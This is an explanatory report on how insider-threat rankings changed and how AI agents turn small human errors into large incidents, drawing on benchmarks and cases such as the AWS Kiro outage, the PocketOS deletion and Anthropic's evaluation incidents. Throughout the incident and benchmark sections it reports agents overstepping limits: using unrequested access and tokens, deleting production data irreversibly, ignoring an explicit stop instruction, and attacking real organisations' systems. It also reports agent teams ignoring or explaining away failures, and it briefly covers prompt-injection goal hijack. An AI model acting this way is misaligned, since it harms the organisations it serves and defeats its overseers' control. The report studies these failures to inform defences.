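ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, publishes an annual review called the Threat Landscape. Insider threat ranked ninth in both the 2018 edition (ENISA, 2019) and the 2020 edition's list of 15 threats (ENISA, 2020), one place below data breaches each time. The category already included accidents. *Insider threat*, a chapter of the 2020 edition, says that insiders may cause harm unintentionally "through carelessness or because of a lack of knowledge".

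In 2021 ENISA replaced the 15 threats with nine broader groups. It dropped insider threat and added a group called non-malicious threats, which covered human errors and misconfigured systems. ENISA then dropped that group from its 2022 list. The 2021 change is only weak evidence that error replaced the insider threat, because a careless administrator who counted under "insider threat" in 2020 would have counted under "non-malicious threats" a year later.

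The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, compiles its Top Threats list from surveys of security professionals. Malicious insiders came sixth of nine threats in 2013 and sixth of 12 in 2016. In 2019 the category, renamed "insider threat", came sixth of 11, and misconfiguration and inadequate change control entered the list in second place. In 2022 insiders dropped off the list, and accidental disclosure of cloud data joined it in eighth place. Insiders were absent again in 2024, when misconfiguration came first.

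Insiders therefore dropped off both lists in the period when errors became more prominent. In the cloud list, however, misconfiguration already ranked second when insiders were sixth, and it fell to third in the year insiders dropped off, so it did not simply take their place.

A more general explanation is that the later lists are organized by what went wrong, while the earlier ones were often organized by who was responsible. Suppose an engineer makes a storage folder public and customer records leak. A list of actors would put this incident under insiders, and a list of faults would put it under misconfiguration. The misconfiguration label is more useful for fixing the folder but less useful for working out why one engineer could expose so much, because it leaves out the engineer's access.

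### Are AI agents the new insiders?

In January 2026 Wendi Whitmore, chief security intelligence officer at the security company Palo Alto Networks, told *The Register* that AI agents were the new insider threat to companies. She reasoned that employers are deploying agents quickly and often giving them broad permissions, so an attacker who takes control of one gains a trusted position inside the company. Rex Booth of SailPoint takes the same view.

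The comparison has some merit, since an agent holds legitimate access. But Whitmore was making a prediction, not reporting a count of breaches, and her company sells defences in the market she was describing. She pointed to Gartner's forecast that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from under 5% in 2025. Wider use gives agents more opportunities to do harm, but it does not show how often they will do so or whether they will do more harm than employees.

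The best-known ranking of risks from agents is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025 by OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. It has no category for insiders. Agent goal hijack, in which an attacker redirects what an agent is trying to do, for example through a prompt injection, ranks first, followed by tool misuse and then identity and privilege abuse. The closest equivalent to a malicious insider is the tenth entry, rogue agents, which depart from their intended function or authorised scope. OWASP's contributors compiled the list from expert judgement as well as known incidents, so it cannot show which risk causes the most damage.

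Several of these entries depend on human decisions, such as which privileges to give an agent. The ninth entry, human-agent trust exploitation, concerns people who rely on an agent's advice or approve its actions when they should not.

Breach records do not follow the new usage either. Verizon's 2026 definition of an internal actor lists full-time employees, independent contractors, interns and other staff. Its 2008 definition fits an agent better because it included an organisation's information systems as well as its people. Under the current rules, if Dana's agent emailed the hospital drawings to the wrong client, an analyst would probably record a misdelivery by an employee. The published category would not show that an agent had sent the email, so a rise in mistakes by agents could appear in the statistics as a rise in human error.

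### Why the rankings disagree

The table sets out the main rankings and shares. Verizon's years are those of the report, which mostly covers breaches from earlier years.

| Year | Source | What it ranked or counted | Insiders' place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | CSI/FBI | Likely attackers, in respondents' opinion | 1st (81–89%) |
| 2001 | CSI/FBI | Likely attackers, in respondents' opinion | 2nd (76%), after hackers |
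| 2007 | CSI | Problems that respondents had detected | 1st, as abuse of network access or email |
| 2008 | Verizon | Breaches its investigators handled | 18% |
| 2010 | Verizon | Breaches, with Secret Service cases added | 48% |
| 2012 | Verizon | Breaches from several contributors | 4% |
| 2013 | Cloud Security Alliance | Cloud threats, in experts' opinion | 6th of 9 |
| 2016 | Carnegie Mellon | Attacks, as respondents attributed them | 27% |
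| 2018 | ENISA | Cyber threats | 9th of 15 |
| 2019 | Cloud Security Alliance | Cloud threats, in experts' opinion | 6th of 11 |
| 2019 | Verizon | Breaches | 34% |
| 2020 | ENISA | Cyber threats | 9th of 15 |
| 2021 | ENISA | Broader groups of threats | Absent; non-malicious threats listed |
| 2022 | Cloud Security Alliance | Cloud threats, in experts' opinion | Absent |
| 2024 | Verizon | Breaches, with more compulsory disclosures | 35% |
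| 2024 | Cloud Security Alliance | Cloud threats, in experts' opinion | Absent; misconfiguration 1st |
| 2025 | Verizon | Breaches | 18% |
| 2025 | OWASP | Risks from AI agents | No such category; rogue agents 10th |
| 2026 | Verizon | Breaches, with more extortion cases | 12% |

Insider threats can look larger or smaller depending on whether a survey counts attacks or affected organisations. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, insiders carried out 27% of attacks, but 47% of organisations had experienced at least one insider incident. A company selling monitoring software has a reason to cite the higher figure.

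Rankings by cost tend to place insiders higher. IBM's *What are insider threats?* reports that external threats are more common, but that breaches begun by malicious insiders were the most expensive kind, at an average of $4.99 million. Such an average covers only breaches that somebody discovered and priced. It also doesn't show which kind costs the economy most in total, since a less expensive kind can cost more overall if it is more frequent.

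Surveys that ask whether organisations feel vulnerable produce the highest figures. eWeek reported on a survey of 472 security professionals in which 90% of organisations felt vulnerable to insider attacks, while about half of the respondents had experienced one in the previous year. Any organisation with employees can reasonably feel vulnerable, so the 90% figure does little to help in choosing between spending on defences against insiders and against outside attackers.

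The definition of an insider also varies between organizations and over time. Verizon's 2008 report listed contractors among business partners, whereas its recent reports count independent contractors as internal. Verizon now classes former employees as external, although CISA still regards them as insiders. The largest difference concerns people who have been deceived. IBM's definition of insider threats includes accounts that criminals have hijacked. Verizon records the criminal as the actor, so its 2026 data attribute every social engineering breach to outsiders, even when an employee handed over the password.

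## How does a mistake grow when an AI agent acts on it?

An AI agent can turn a small human error into a large one because it often has broad access, guesses when something is unclear, and can take many actions before anyone checks. The original error is usually ordinary, such as a vague request or an out-of-date list. Researchers have tested most of these effects in simulated offices and software projects, and agents overreached in all of the tests. The results are a poor guide to how often this happens at work because most of the tests were designed to encourage overreach.

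### More access than the task needs

Suppose an employee asks an agent to draft a follow-up email to a customer. The agent needs only the customer's contact record, but it runs under the employee's account, which can also open private sales notes and a manager's mailbox. It searches both to improve the draft and includes a confidential remark about the customer's finances. The latent error was the agent's unnecessary access, which a person writing the same email might never have used.

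In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks, each with an authorised way to finish the work and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. The models that completed at least 90% of the tasks also took an unauthorised step in 43% to 61% of runs. The shortcuts were mostly unnecessary, because 86% of the tasks analysed had at least one run that succeeded without an unauthorised step. The most common violation was collecting too much data early in the task.

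Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, studied which tools agents choose. Each of their 544 scenarios offered three narrow tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios before trying all three narrow ones. Temporary faults, such as a dropped connection, made this more likely. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only five scenarios, but in 13 it switched to a powerful tool after trying one narrow tool, and in 35 it switched after trying two. *FORTIS* (2026) finds that models also treat a missing optional feature as permission to use a more powerful tool that has it.

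The two larger studies got different results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the strongest models. It overreached in 57% of the runs by Cao and colleagues but in fewer than 10% of the scenarios by Yang and colleagues. This is probably because the powerful tools in the second study didn't improve the result, whereas access to a manager's mailbox in the first could improve an email. If so, an agent may leave useless access alone but still use any access that helps with the task.

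An agent can also affect systems it cannot access directly. Goel describes an agent that runs in an isolated environment but can start the company's software-release process. That process has its own production passwords, so the agent can use it to change a live system.

### Guesses in place of instructions

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "plan my day efficiently". With only the word "efficiently" to guide it, the agent cancels a doctor's appointment to make more time for work.

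Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of vague wording on 69 routine maintenance tasks for software systems in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. They wrote each request in 32 versions, varying how clearly it stated the action, how clearly it identified the target, and how much damage an error could do. The system and the correct action stayed the same, and the agents ran without permission prompts.

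Requests that described their target vaguely did the most harm. When the request named the target exactly, the agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. At the vaguest level, where a phrase such as "the old one" could fit several objects, the share fell to 8.6%. The agents usually picked a plausible object and went ahead. Depending on the model and software, they changed the wrong thing or did too much in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The tests mostly used smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the strongest models may do better.

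The amount of possible damage made almost no difference to whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the task involved a contained system and in 64.0% when it involved a shared or live one.

Newer models still exceed their authority. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), four current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, did so in 19.2% of runs on 286 tasks based on 44 real cases. In the paper's opening example, a user asks which emails she could delete, and the agent deletes some of them while preparing its list. More reasoning effort made little difference (19.3% at the low setting, 19.1% at the high one). *SNARE* (2026) reports almost the same rate for coding agents, 19.51%, but the match may be a coincidence because both rates depend on how the researchers built their tasks.

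Stating the limits of a task helps, though it is unclear by how much. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overeager Coding Agents*. One agent never overreached when the request spelled out what it could touch, but overreached in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that passage. The difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points when they also varied other features of the scenarios. In the paper's opening example, three of four agents asked to tidy a folder of five files deleted the one that held the only copy of some production passwords.

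### Harmless steps and false premises

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test run in which the disk filled up while an agent was building a software project. The agent looked for the largest folder, found one that the project did not need, and deleted it. Each step was reasonable, but the folder held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The automatic scoring counted the task as solved.

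Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in 2,518 runs. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. The count is approximate because the two AI judges disagreed more about safety than about other questions. A search for suspicious keywords missed 77% of the unsafe actions, probably because a command to delete a folder looks the same whether or not another copy exists.

An agent can also leak data through a series of steps that are each allowed and harmless on their own. For example, it may open a salary file for a manager, summarise it, and post the summary in a project channel that contractors can read.

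A false premise can do harm over many steps. Dana's out-of-date list marked the hospital extension as finished. Her agent might use the list to choose which folders to remove, then to judge that nobody needs the drawings, and then to report that it removed only finished projects. The report would look like confirmation, although it relies on the same wrong list. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes this pattern, in which agents on long tasks commit to an assumption early and then treat later results as support for it.

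Rahman and colleagues found that, in software tasks, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. These tasks averaged 28 steps. At a constant 3% risk per step, a run of that length would have about a 43% chance of containing no mistake (0.97²⁸ ≈ 0.43). Some of the gap between the two error rates may reflect hard tasks, which produce many errors whether or not one causes the next. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake.

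The damage may appear several steps after its cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failed runs and found a median of five recorded links between the original fault and the first visible symptom. Often, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it.

An agent can also lose a correct instruction. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long task the software may replace the earlier conversation with a summary. In one scenario in *The Missing Boundary* (2026), a user told an agent to delete no messages and to wait for confirmation. The summary omitted that instruction, and the agent deleted three messages. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) explains that software that keeps whatever helps with the task is likely to drop a prohibition that has not yet been relevant.

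### The colleague who would have asked

Before her firm had an agent, Dana might have asked a technician to clear the shared drive. He might have remembered the hospital dispute, or at least asked whether she was sure. In Reason's Swiss cheese model, he was one of the slices, or layers of defence, although nobody had planned him as a safeguard. The firm could therefore remove him without noticing that it had lost one.

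Agents can ask questions too, but how often they do varies by model. In tests by Ji and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for clarification in 38% to 45% of runs, depending on the software around it, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in fewer than 2%. Agents asked more often when the target was unclear, but hardly more often when a mistake would do more damage.

Zhang and colleagues gave their agents a simulated user to consult. The agents consulted it before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overreached in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the software and the kind of task. Since the agents chose when to ask, this does not prove that asking prevented overreach. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised action the agents proposed, whereas a busy manager might approve some of them.

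### Do teams of agents check each other?

A company might try to replace the missing colleague with more agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents is as careful as one agent running on the same model.

In their main experiment, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They worked from 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100. The researchers told the agents to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between missing more cases and spending more.

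The single agent did the whole job. In the team, a project manager agent divided the work among eight coder agents, which could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four.

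Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a shared problem to the others. The coders tended to keep to their own parts. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Some agents saw the failure and ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent.

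These differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted for 84% of the average gap on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task, which was not statistically significant. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so even the 84% does not prove that they caused the gap.

Adding a group chat did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable change was to have the project manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by an average of 32 percentage points over the ordinary team.

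In a third set of tests, on consulting proposals, teams of Opus 4.1 agents scored clearly worse on ethics than a single agent. The gap was smaller for most other models. All the models came from Anthropic and the goals conflicted by design, so the size of the gap may not carry over to ordinary work. Still, the sepsis experiment suggests that people setting up a team can introduce a latent error by assigning every part of the job but forgetting to make anyone responsible for the whole.

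### Speed and a simple model of damage

An agent's speed matters because people take time to notice trouble and respond. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) gives the example of an agent that overwhelms a database with repeated or inefficient queries. A person running the same slow query by hand would probably stop after a few. The paper lists this as a risk but does not measure it. Researchers have tested the effects of speed less than those of guessing or overreach, but there is a reported case of an agent deleting the production database of the company PocketOS in nine seconds.

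A simple formula shows how speed combines with other factors:

damage = actions per minute × minutes until stopped × loss per action × share that cannot be undone

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose Dana deletes files by hand, using her out-of-date list, at three files per minute. Somebody stops her after ten minutes. Redrawing a lost file costs $50, and one file in ten cannot be recovered:

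3 × 10 × $50 × 0.10 = $150

An agent working from the same list deletes 300 files per minute, and everything else stays the same:

300 × 10 × $50 × 0.10 = $15,000

The table changes one factor at a time from the agent's starting point.

| Case | Files deleted | Loss per file | Cannot be undone | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, by hand | 30 | $50 | 10% | $150 |
| Agent | 3,000 | $50 | 10% | $15,000 |
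| Agent slowed to 30 files per minute | 300 | $50 | 10% | $1,500 |
| Agent stopped after one minute | 300 | $50 | 10% | $1,500 |
| Agent limited to files worth $5 | 3,000 | $5 | 10% | $1,500 |
| Agent with better backups | 3,000 | $50 | 1% | $1,500 |
| Agent left running for 20 minutes | 3,412 | $50 | 10% | $17,060 |
| Agent that also empties the recycle bin | 3,000 | $50 | 100% | $150,000 |

The formula multiplies the factors, so reducing any one of them to a tenth has the same effect. The factor that matters most is therefore the one that can be reduced furthest in practice. In this example, the agent does more damage than Dana only because it works faster. Somebody would have to stop it within six seconds to limit its damage to hers through faster intervention alone.

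The agent's access limits how much damage extra speed or time can add, however. Dana's permission prompt covered 3,412 files, and once they are gone this mistake can do no more harm, so doubling the running time adds only $2,060. Recovery matters most in this example, because the damage varies much more with the share that cannot be undone. Emptying the recycle bin multiplies the damage by ten, while a complete backup would bring the cost of lost files to zero however fast the agent worked.

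For other mistakes, the loss per action matters far more than speed. If an agent emails a client list to a stranger, one action does all the damage and nobody can reliably undo it. The same is true of a single command that deletes a whole database. The formula also gives every file the same value, although the hospital drawings might be worth more than everything else on the drive.

### Is the permission the real problem?

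A bad permission is dangerous with any tool. An administrator with too much access can destroy a database with one command, and an ordinary script can destroy one as fast as an agent can. Ji and colleagues based some of their tasks on the deletion of a production database at GitLab in 2017, years before companies used agents of this kind.

Their results also support the objection. The instructions were vague in the same ways across tasks, but how often agents exceeded the permitted scope depended heavily on what they could change. On tasks that changed a single object, such as a file or a code branch, they exceeded it in 14% to 38% of runs, depending on the type of task. On tasks that involved shared controls for live systems, the figures were 60% and 77%.

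An agent's access limits how much harm it can do, but its design also affects how often that harm occurs. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in several agent products on the same scenarios, with the same files. It overreached in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in 27.7% in Claude Code, which the researchers ran in a more permissive mode.

An agent may also use spare access that a script would leave unused. A script that copies sales figures every night may have access to the manager's mailbox for years without causing harm, because it will never open the mailbox unless somebody programs it to. An agent with the same job and access may open the mailbox without being programmed to, if it finds a use for it.

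The objection is hardest to assess when the alternative to an agent is a person, because these benchmarks compare agents only with other agents. They don't measure whether a hurried administrator with the same access and the same vague request would do better.

### Can agents prevent human mistakes?

Agents could also reduce error. A program does not get tired, so it can check the last of 3,412 file names as carefully as the first. Automating routine work could remove some opportunities for slips. For example, an agent that takes a client's address from the contract will not pick the wrong "Chris" out of haste.

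An agent may pick the wrong target even when the request names the right one exactly. Given such requests, the agents tested by Ji and colleagues changed something else in 9.6% of the runs in which they acted.

Many specialists think AI can help. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts to rank areas for work on AI security. Research into AI that writes more secure code ranked fifth in importance, while permission frameworks for agents ranked third. The paper also recommends using AI to audit systems at scale. The ranking reflects what experts consider worth pursuing, and some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell related services.

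Rahman and colleagues provide more direct evidence that automated checks catch errors. They trained a small model to review several attempts at a task and choose the best one. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of command-line tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repairs. They also found that agents solved 72% of software tasks after a first mistake, compared with 19% of computer-use tasks, because failing tests exposed the software errors. These were all agents' mistakes, but similar checks might also catch people's mistakes in code. They would not necessarily catch an email sent to the wrong client, which produces no error message.

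Neither group measured whether people who work with agents cause fewer incidents. A fair comparison would include the size of the mistakes as well as their number. In the worked example, the agent does 100 times as much damage as Dana each time it uses the wrong list, so it would have to make that mistake less than a hundredth as often to do less harm overall. If a speed limit cut its damage to $1,500, that threshold would rise to a tenth.

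## What do recorded incidents show?

In the best-documented incidents, a person's mistake gave an AI agent too much access or false information, the agent took a harmful step that nobody had asked for, and no safeguard stopped it. The companies involved mostly agree about what happened but disagree about whether the fault lay with the user, the agent or the systems around them. These cases are good evidence of how such accidents happen, but they cannot show how common the accidents are or whether people doing the same work would have caused fewer.

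### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, a service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, had an outage after engineers let an AI agent change it. Amazon traces the outage to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job). The company told the Financial Times that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". The extra permissions were a latent error.

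The agent was Kiro, a coding tool that Amazon developed and sells. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Rebuilding from nothing can be a sensible way to repair a test system, but on a production system it leaves customers without service until the rebuilding is finished.

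AWS normally required a second person to approve such changes, but the engineers in this case did not need that approval. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. Kiro's permission prompt also did not prevent the deletion. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, and that users configure which actions it can take. Amazon does not say in its statements whether the engineer had turned the prompts off or had approved the deletion.

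The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the Financial Times. It affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of the company's 39 geographic regions. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

In its published reply, Amazon called the outage "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It had earlier told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. Neither statement contradicts the account of what Kiro did. Amazon and the newspaper's sources differ mainly over which of several causes to name. The sources are anonymous and Amazon sells the tool, so both accounts should be read with some caution.

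Accounts of a reported second outage conflict more sharply. Amazon employees told the newspaper that it involved the company's AI assistant, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then said in its published reply that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the failure was in an internal system.

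After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. The Decoder argues that adding such safeguards only after the outage is hard to reconcile with calling it user error. This argument is weak because a company would sensibly require peer review after a purely human mistake too. The new rule does suggest that Amazon did not think correcting one role was enough.

Amazon is right that the role would have been dangerous no matter who used it, but a person asked to make a limited change might never have considered deleting the whole environment.

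### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings and customers. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the company's production database. The founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day, and the hosting provider, Railway, gave its own version a few days later.

The human mistake involved a token for Railway's service. Crane explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that he created the token to add and remove web domains. It could also delete data, and it remained in a file that the agent could read.

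The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it found that two credentials did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a token and found the one for domains in a file unrelated to its task. It then used the token to delete, in nine seconds, a storage volume that held the live database.

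Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo such a deletion, while its API, the interface through which programs send commands, deleted immediately and without asking for confirmation. Crane had also given the agent written safety rules, but rules in a prompt do not restrict a token's permissions.

The next day, a Saturday, the rental firms that were Crane's customers no longer had any record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, and Crane announced the recovery in a post that Tom's Hardware dates to 27 April. He wrote his original account before then, so it describes losses that turned out to be temporary.

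In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) reported for ABC News that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored the data 30 minutes after he connected with Crane. However, Crane had already waited more than 30 hours when he published his account. For his customers, the length of the outage depended mostly on how long it took to reach someone who could restore the data.

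The two companies also describe the token differently. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", and that nothing warned him of this when he created one. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. PocketOS's token had account-wide access, the broadest kind. But Abdelwahab conceded that the set-up process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

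Railway's account of whether narrower tokens existed is more specific and probably correct, but it does not fully answer Crane's complaint. The tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited in where they work, but he mentions no limit on which operations they can perform. A token restricted to the production project might therefore still have been able to delete the production database. Railway's more detailed permissions belonged to a separate login method designed for outside applications.

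Cooper told ABC News that somebody had "granted" a "rogue customer AI" a token with full permissions. "Granted" is misleading, since Crane and Abdelwahab both say the agent found the token on its own. This is a case of what Goel calls ambient authority.

Crane also published what he called the agent's confession. When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. This fits the known events, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A language model writes such an explanation afterwards, in reply to a question that already implies guilt, and the result may be plausible but inaccurate.

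### Anthropic's security tests

Anthropic had to revise its explanation of a much larger failure, partly because it had relied on what its models wrote about themselves. The company tests how well its models can break into computer systems, and outside firms build some of the test environments. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed that a misunderstanding with one of these firms, Irregular, had left environments connected to the internet when they should have been sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) does not explain which company expected the other to close the connection. Neither company knew it was open. Anthropic's instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, when in fact they had access they should not have had.

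The exercise required the models to break into a fictional company's computers and find a piece of hidden information. In three incidents, they instead gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same organisation in four runs. The other two incidents involved Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model, in one run each.

Anthropic lists several missing barriers that might have helped. Nobody had checked every route to the internet before the tests began, and nobody monitored the logs during them. The instructions set no limits on where the models could search. The models also ran without the misuse safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public products. This was deliberate, because the tests measure what a model can do without them, but it left a sealed environment as the main protection.

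In the most serious incident, Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of an organisation's production data. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems before it was taken down. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic found the three incidents, which affected six runs, by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. That is one incident per 47,000 runs, or one affected run in about 23,500. The rate that matters most is how often models attacked real systems when they had an open connection, but it can't be calculated because Anthropic does not say how many runs had one. If only 600 did (a number invented for illustration), the rate would be 1%.

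In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed a set of transcripts that included it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using automated filters and Claude, and found no other case of similar severity.

The larger revision concerned the cause. In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the model. It meant that people had set up the tests badly and the models had reasonably mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September it withdrew that judgement. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the systems were simulated, and that the models were reckless in pursuing their task.

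For part of the evidence, researchers re-ran the models from points in the original transcripts after changing what the models could see. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped by itself in the real incident once it concluded that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the re-runs. Opus 4.7 responded better, going ahead much less often when it saw hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

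Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. So the human mistake was necessary for the incidents, but it does not explain why the models kept going. A separate case supports this reading. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

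Nearly everything known about the four incidents comes from Anthropic. The company has published one of the transcripts and signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, for an outside investigation.

### Bad advice and an ignored instruction

An AI system can contribute to an accident without taking any action. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon's shopping website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that locked customers out of checkout for six hours. Amazon says that only one of the outages it reviewed involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an out-of-date internal wiki, and did not catch the mistake. The latent error was the old wiki page, like Dana's old list of finished projects.

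Amazon said its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have", acknowledging a missing barrier without describing it. AI's role in the other outages is disputed. According to a later article in Fortune (2026), an internal document originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting about the incidents. The deletion could have been a cover-up or a correction. Amazon says none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

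Some incidents involve no obvious mistake by the user. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team publicly admitted a critical bug in the feature meant to restrain the agent. Crane was arguing that Cursor was to blame for a loss of his own, but the admission makes this example fairly reliable.

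Cases with an attacker, and their losses, should be counted separately from the accidents described here. If a thief took over a company's agent and used it to move money, the case would show how useful an agent's access is to a criminal, but it would not show what agents do when a well-meaning employee makes a mistake.

### Is "user error" a fair verdict?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that blaming the human operator of a highly automated system can protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

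Amazon's verdict on the Cost Explorer outage partly fits this description. Managers had set a goal for 80% of staff to use Kiro every week and tracked how many did, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. If an employer urges its engineers to use an agent, gives the agent their permissions and does not require a second approval, calling the outcome "user error" treats several management decisions as one engineer's mistake. It is also unclear who the user was, because the person who misconfigured the role may not have been the person who ran Kiro.

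Elish's account does not completely fit the Amazon incident, however. Elish wrote about operators who had little real control, whereas Amazon's engineer was using a tool that asks permission by default. Amazon also did not name an engineer in its statement, and it announced a change in procedure as the remedy. Reason would have approved of this remedy because it does not depend on the next engineer being more careful.

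The "not AI" part of Amazon's verdict is weaker than the part that blames user error. The outage would not have happened if the role had carried narrower permissions or if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair, and a second reviewer would probably have stopped the deletion. The outage needed several conditions at once, so finding user error does not rule out AI error, or vice versa.

After the PocketOS deletion, the user, Crane, blamed Cursor, Railway and the way Railway stored backups, and said little about his own part. The Daily WTF, a website about software blunders, criticised Railway's tokens but also asked why PocketOS had kept one in its code. That question seems fair, because Crane was responsible for leaving the token where the agent could find it and for having no recent copy of the data outside Railway. The deletion itself is harder to call user error, because no user requested it,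 approved it or had time to prevent it.

Anthropic first attributed the incidents to human error, calling them an operational failure, which placed little blame on the models it sells. It did not blame an individual, and it wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. To its credit, it published the correction itself and explained that it had rushed to disclose and had drawn strong conclusions from what the models stated in their reasoning. The episode suggests treating early findings of human error with caution, especially when they come from the company that built the agent.

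The category "human error" still has some use, because the role, the token and the open connection were all real errors that people could have found beforehand. But it is a poor guide to who is to blame, because the person who made the error, the person using the agent and the person who could have added a barrier were often different people.

### How Cyera gathered its 188 cases

Several organisations have compiled collections of incidents. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, one of the largest, comes from Cyera, a company that sells data security products. It identifies 344 verified cases of harm to organisations between September 2023 and May 2026. In 188 of them, AI systems caused the harm without any outside attacker.

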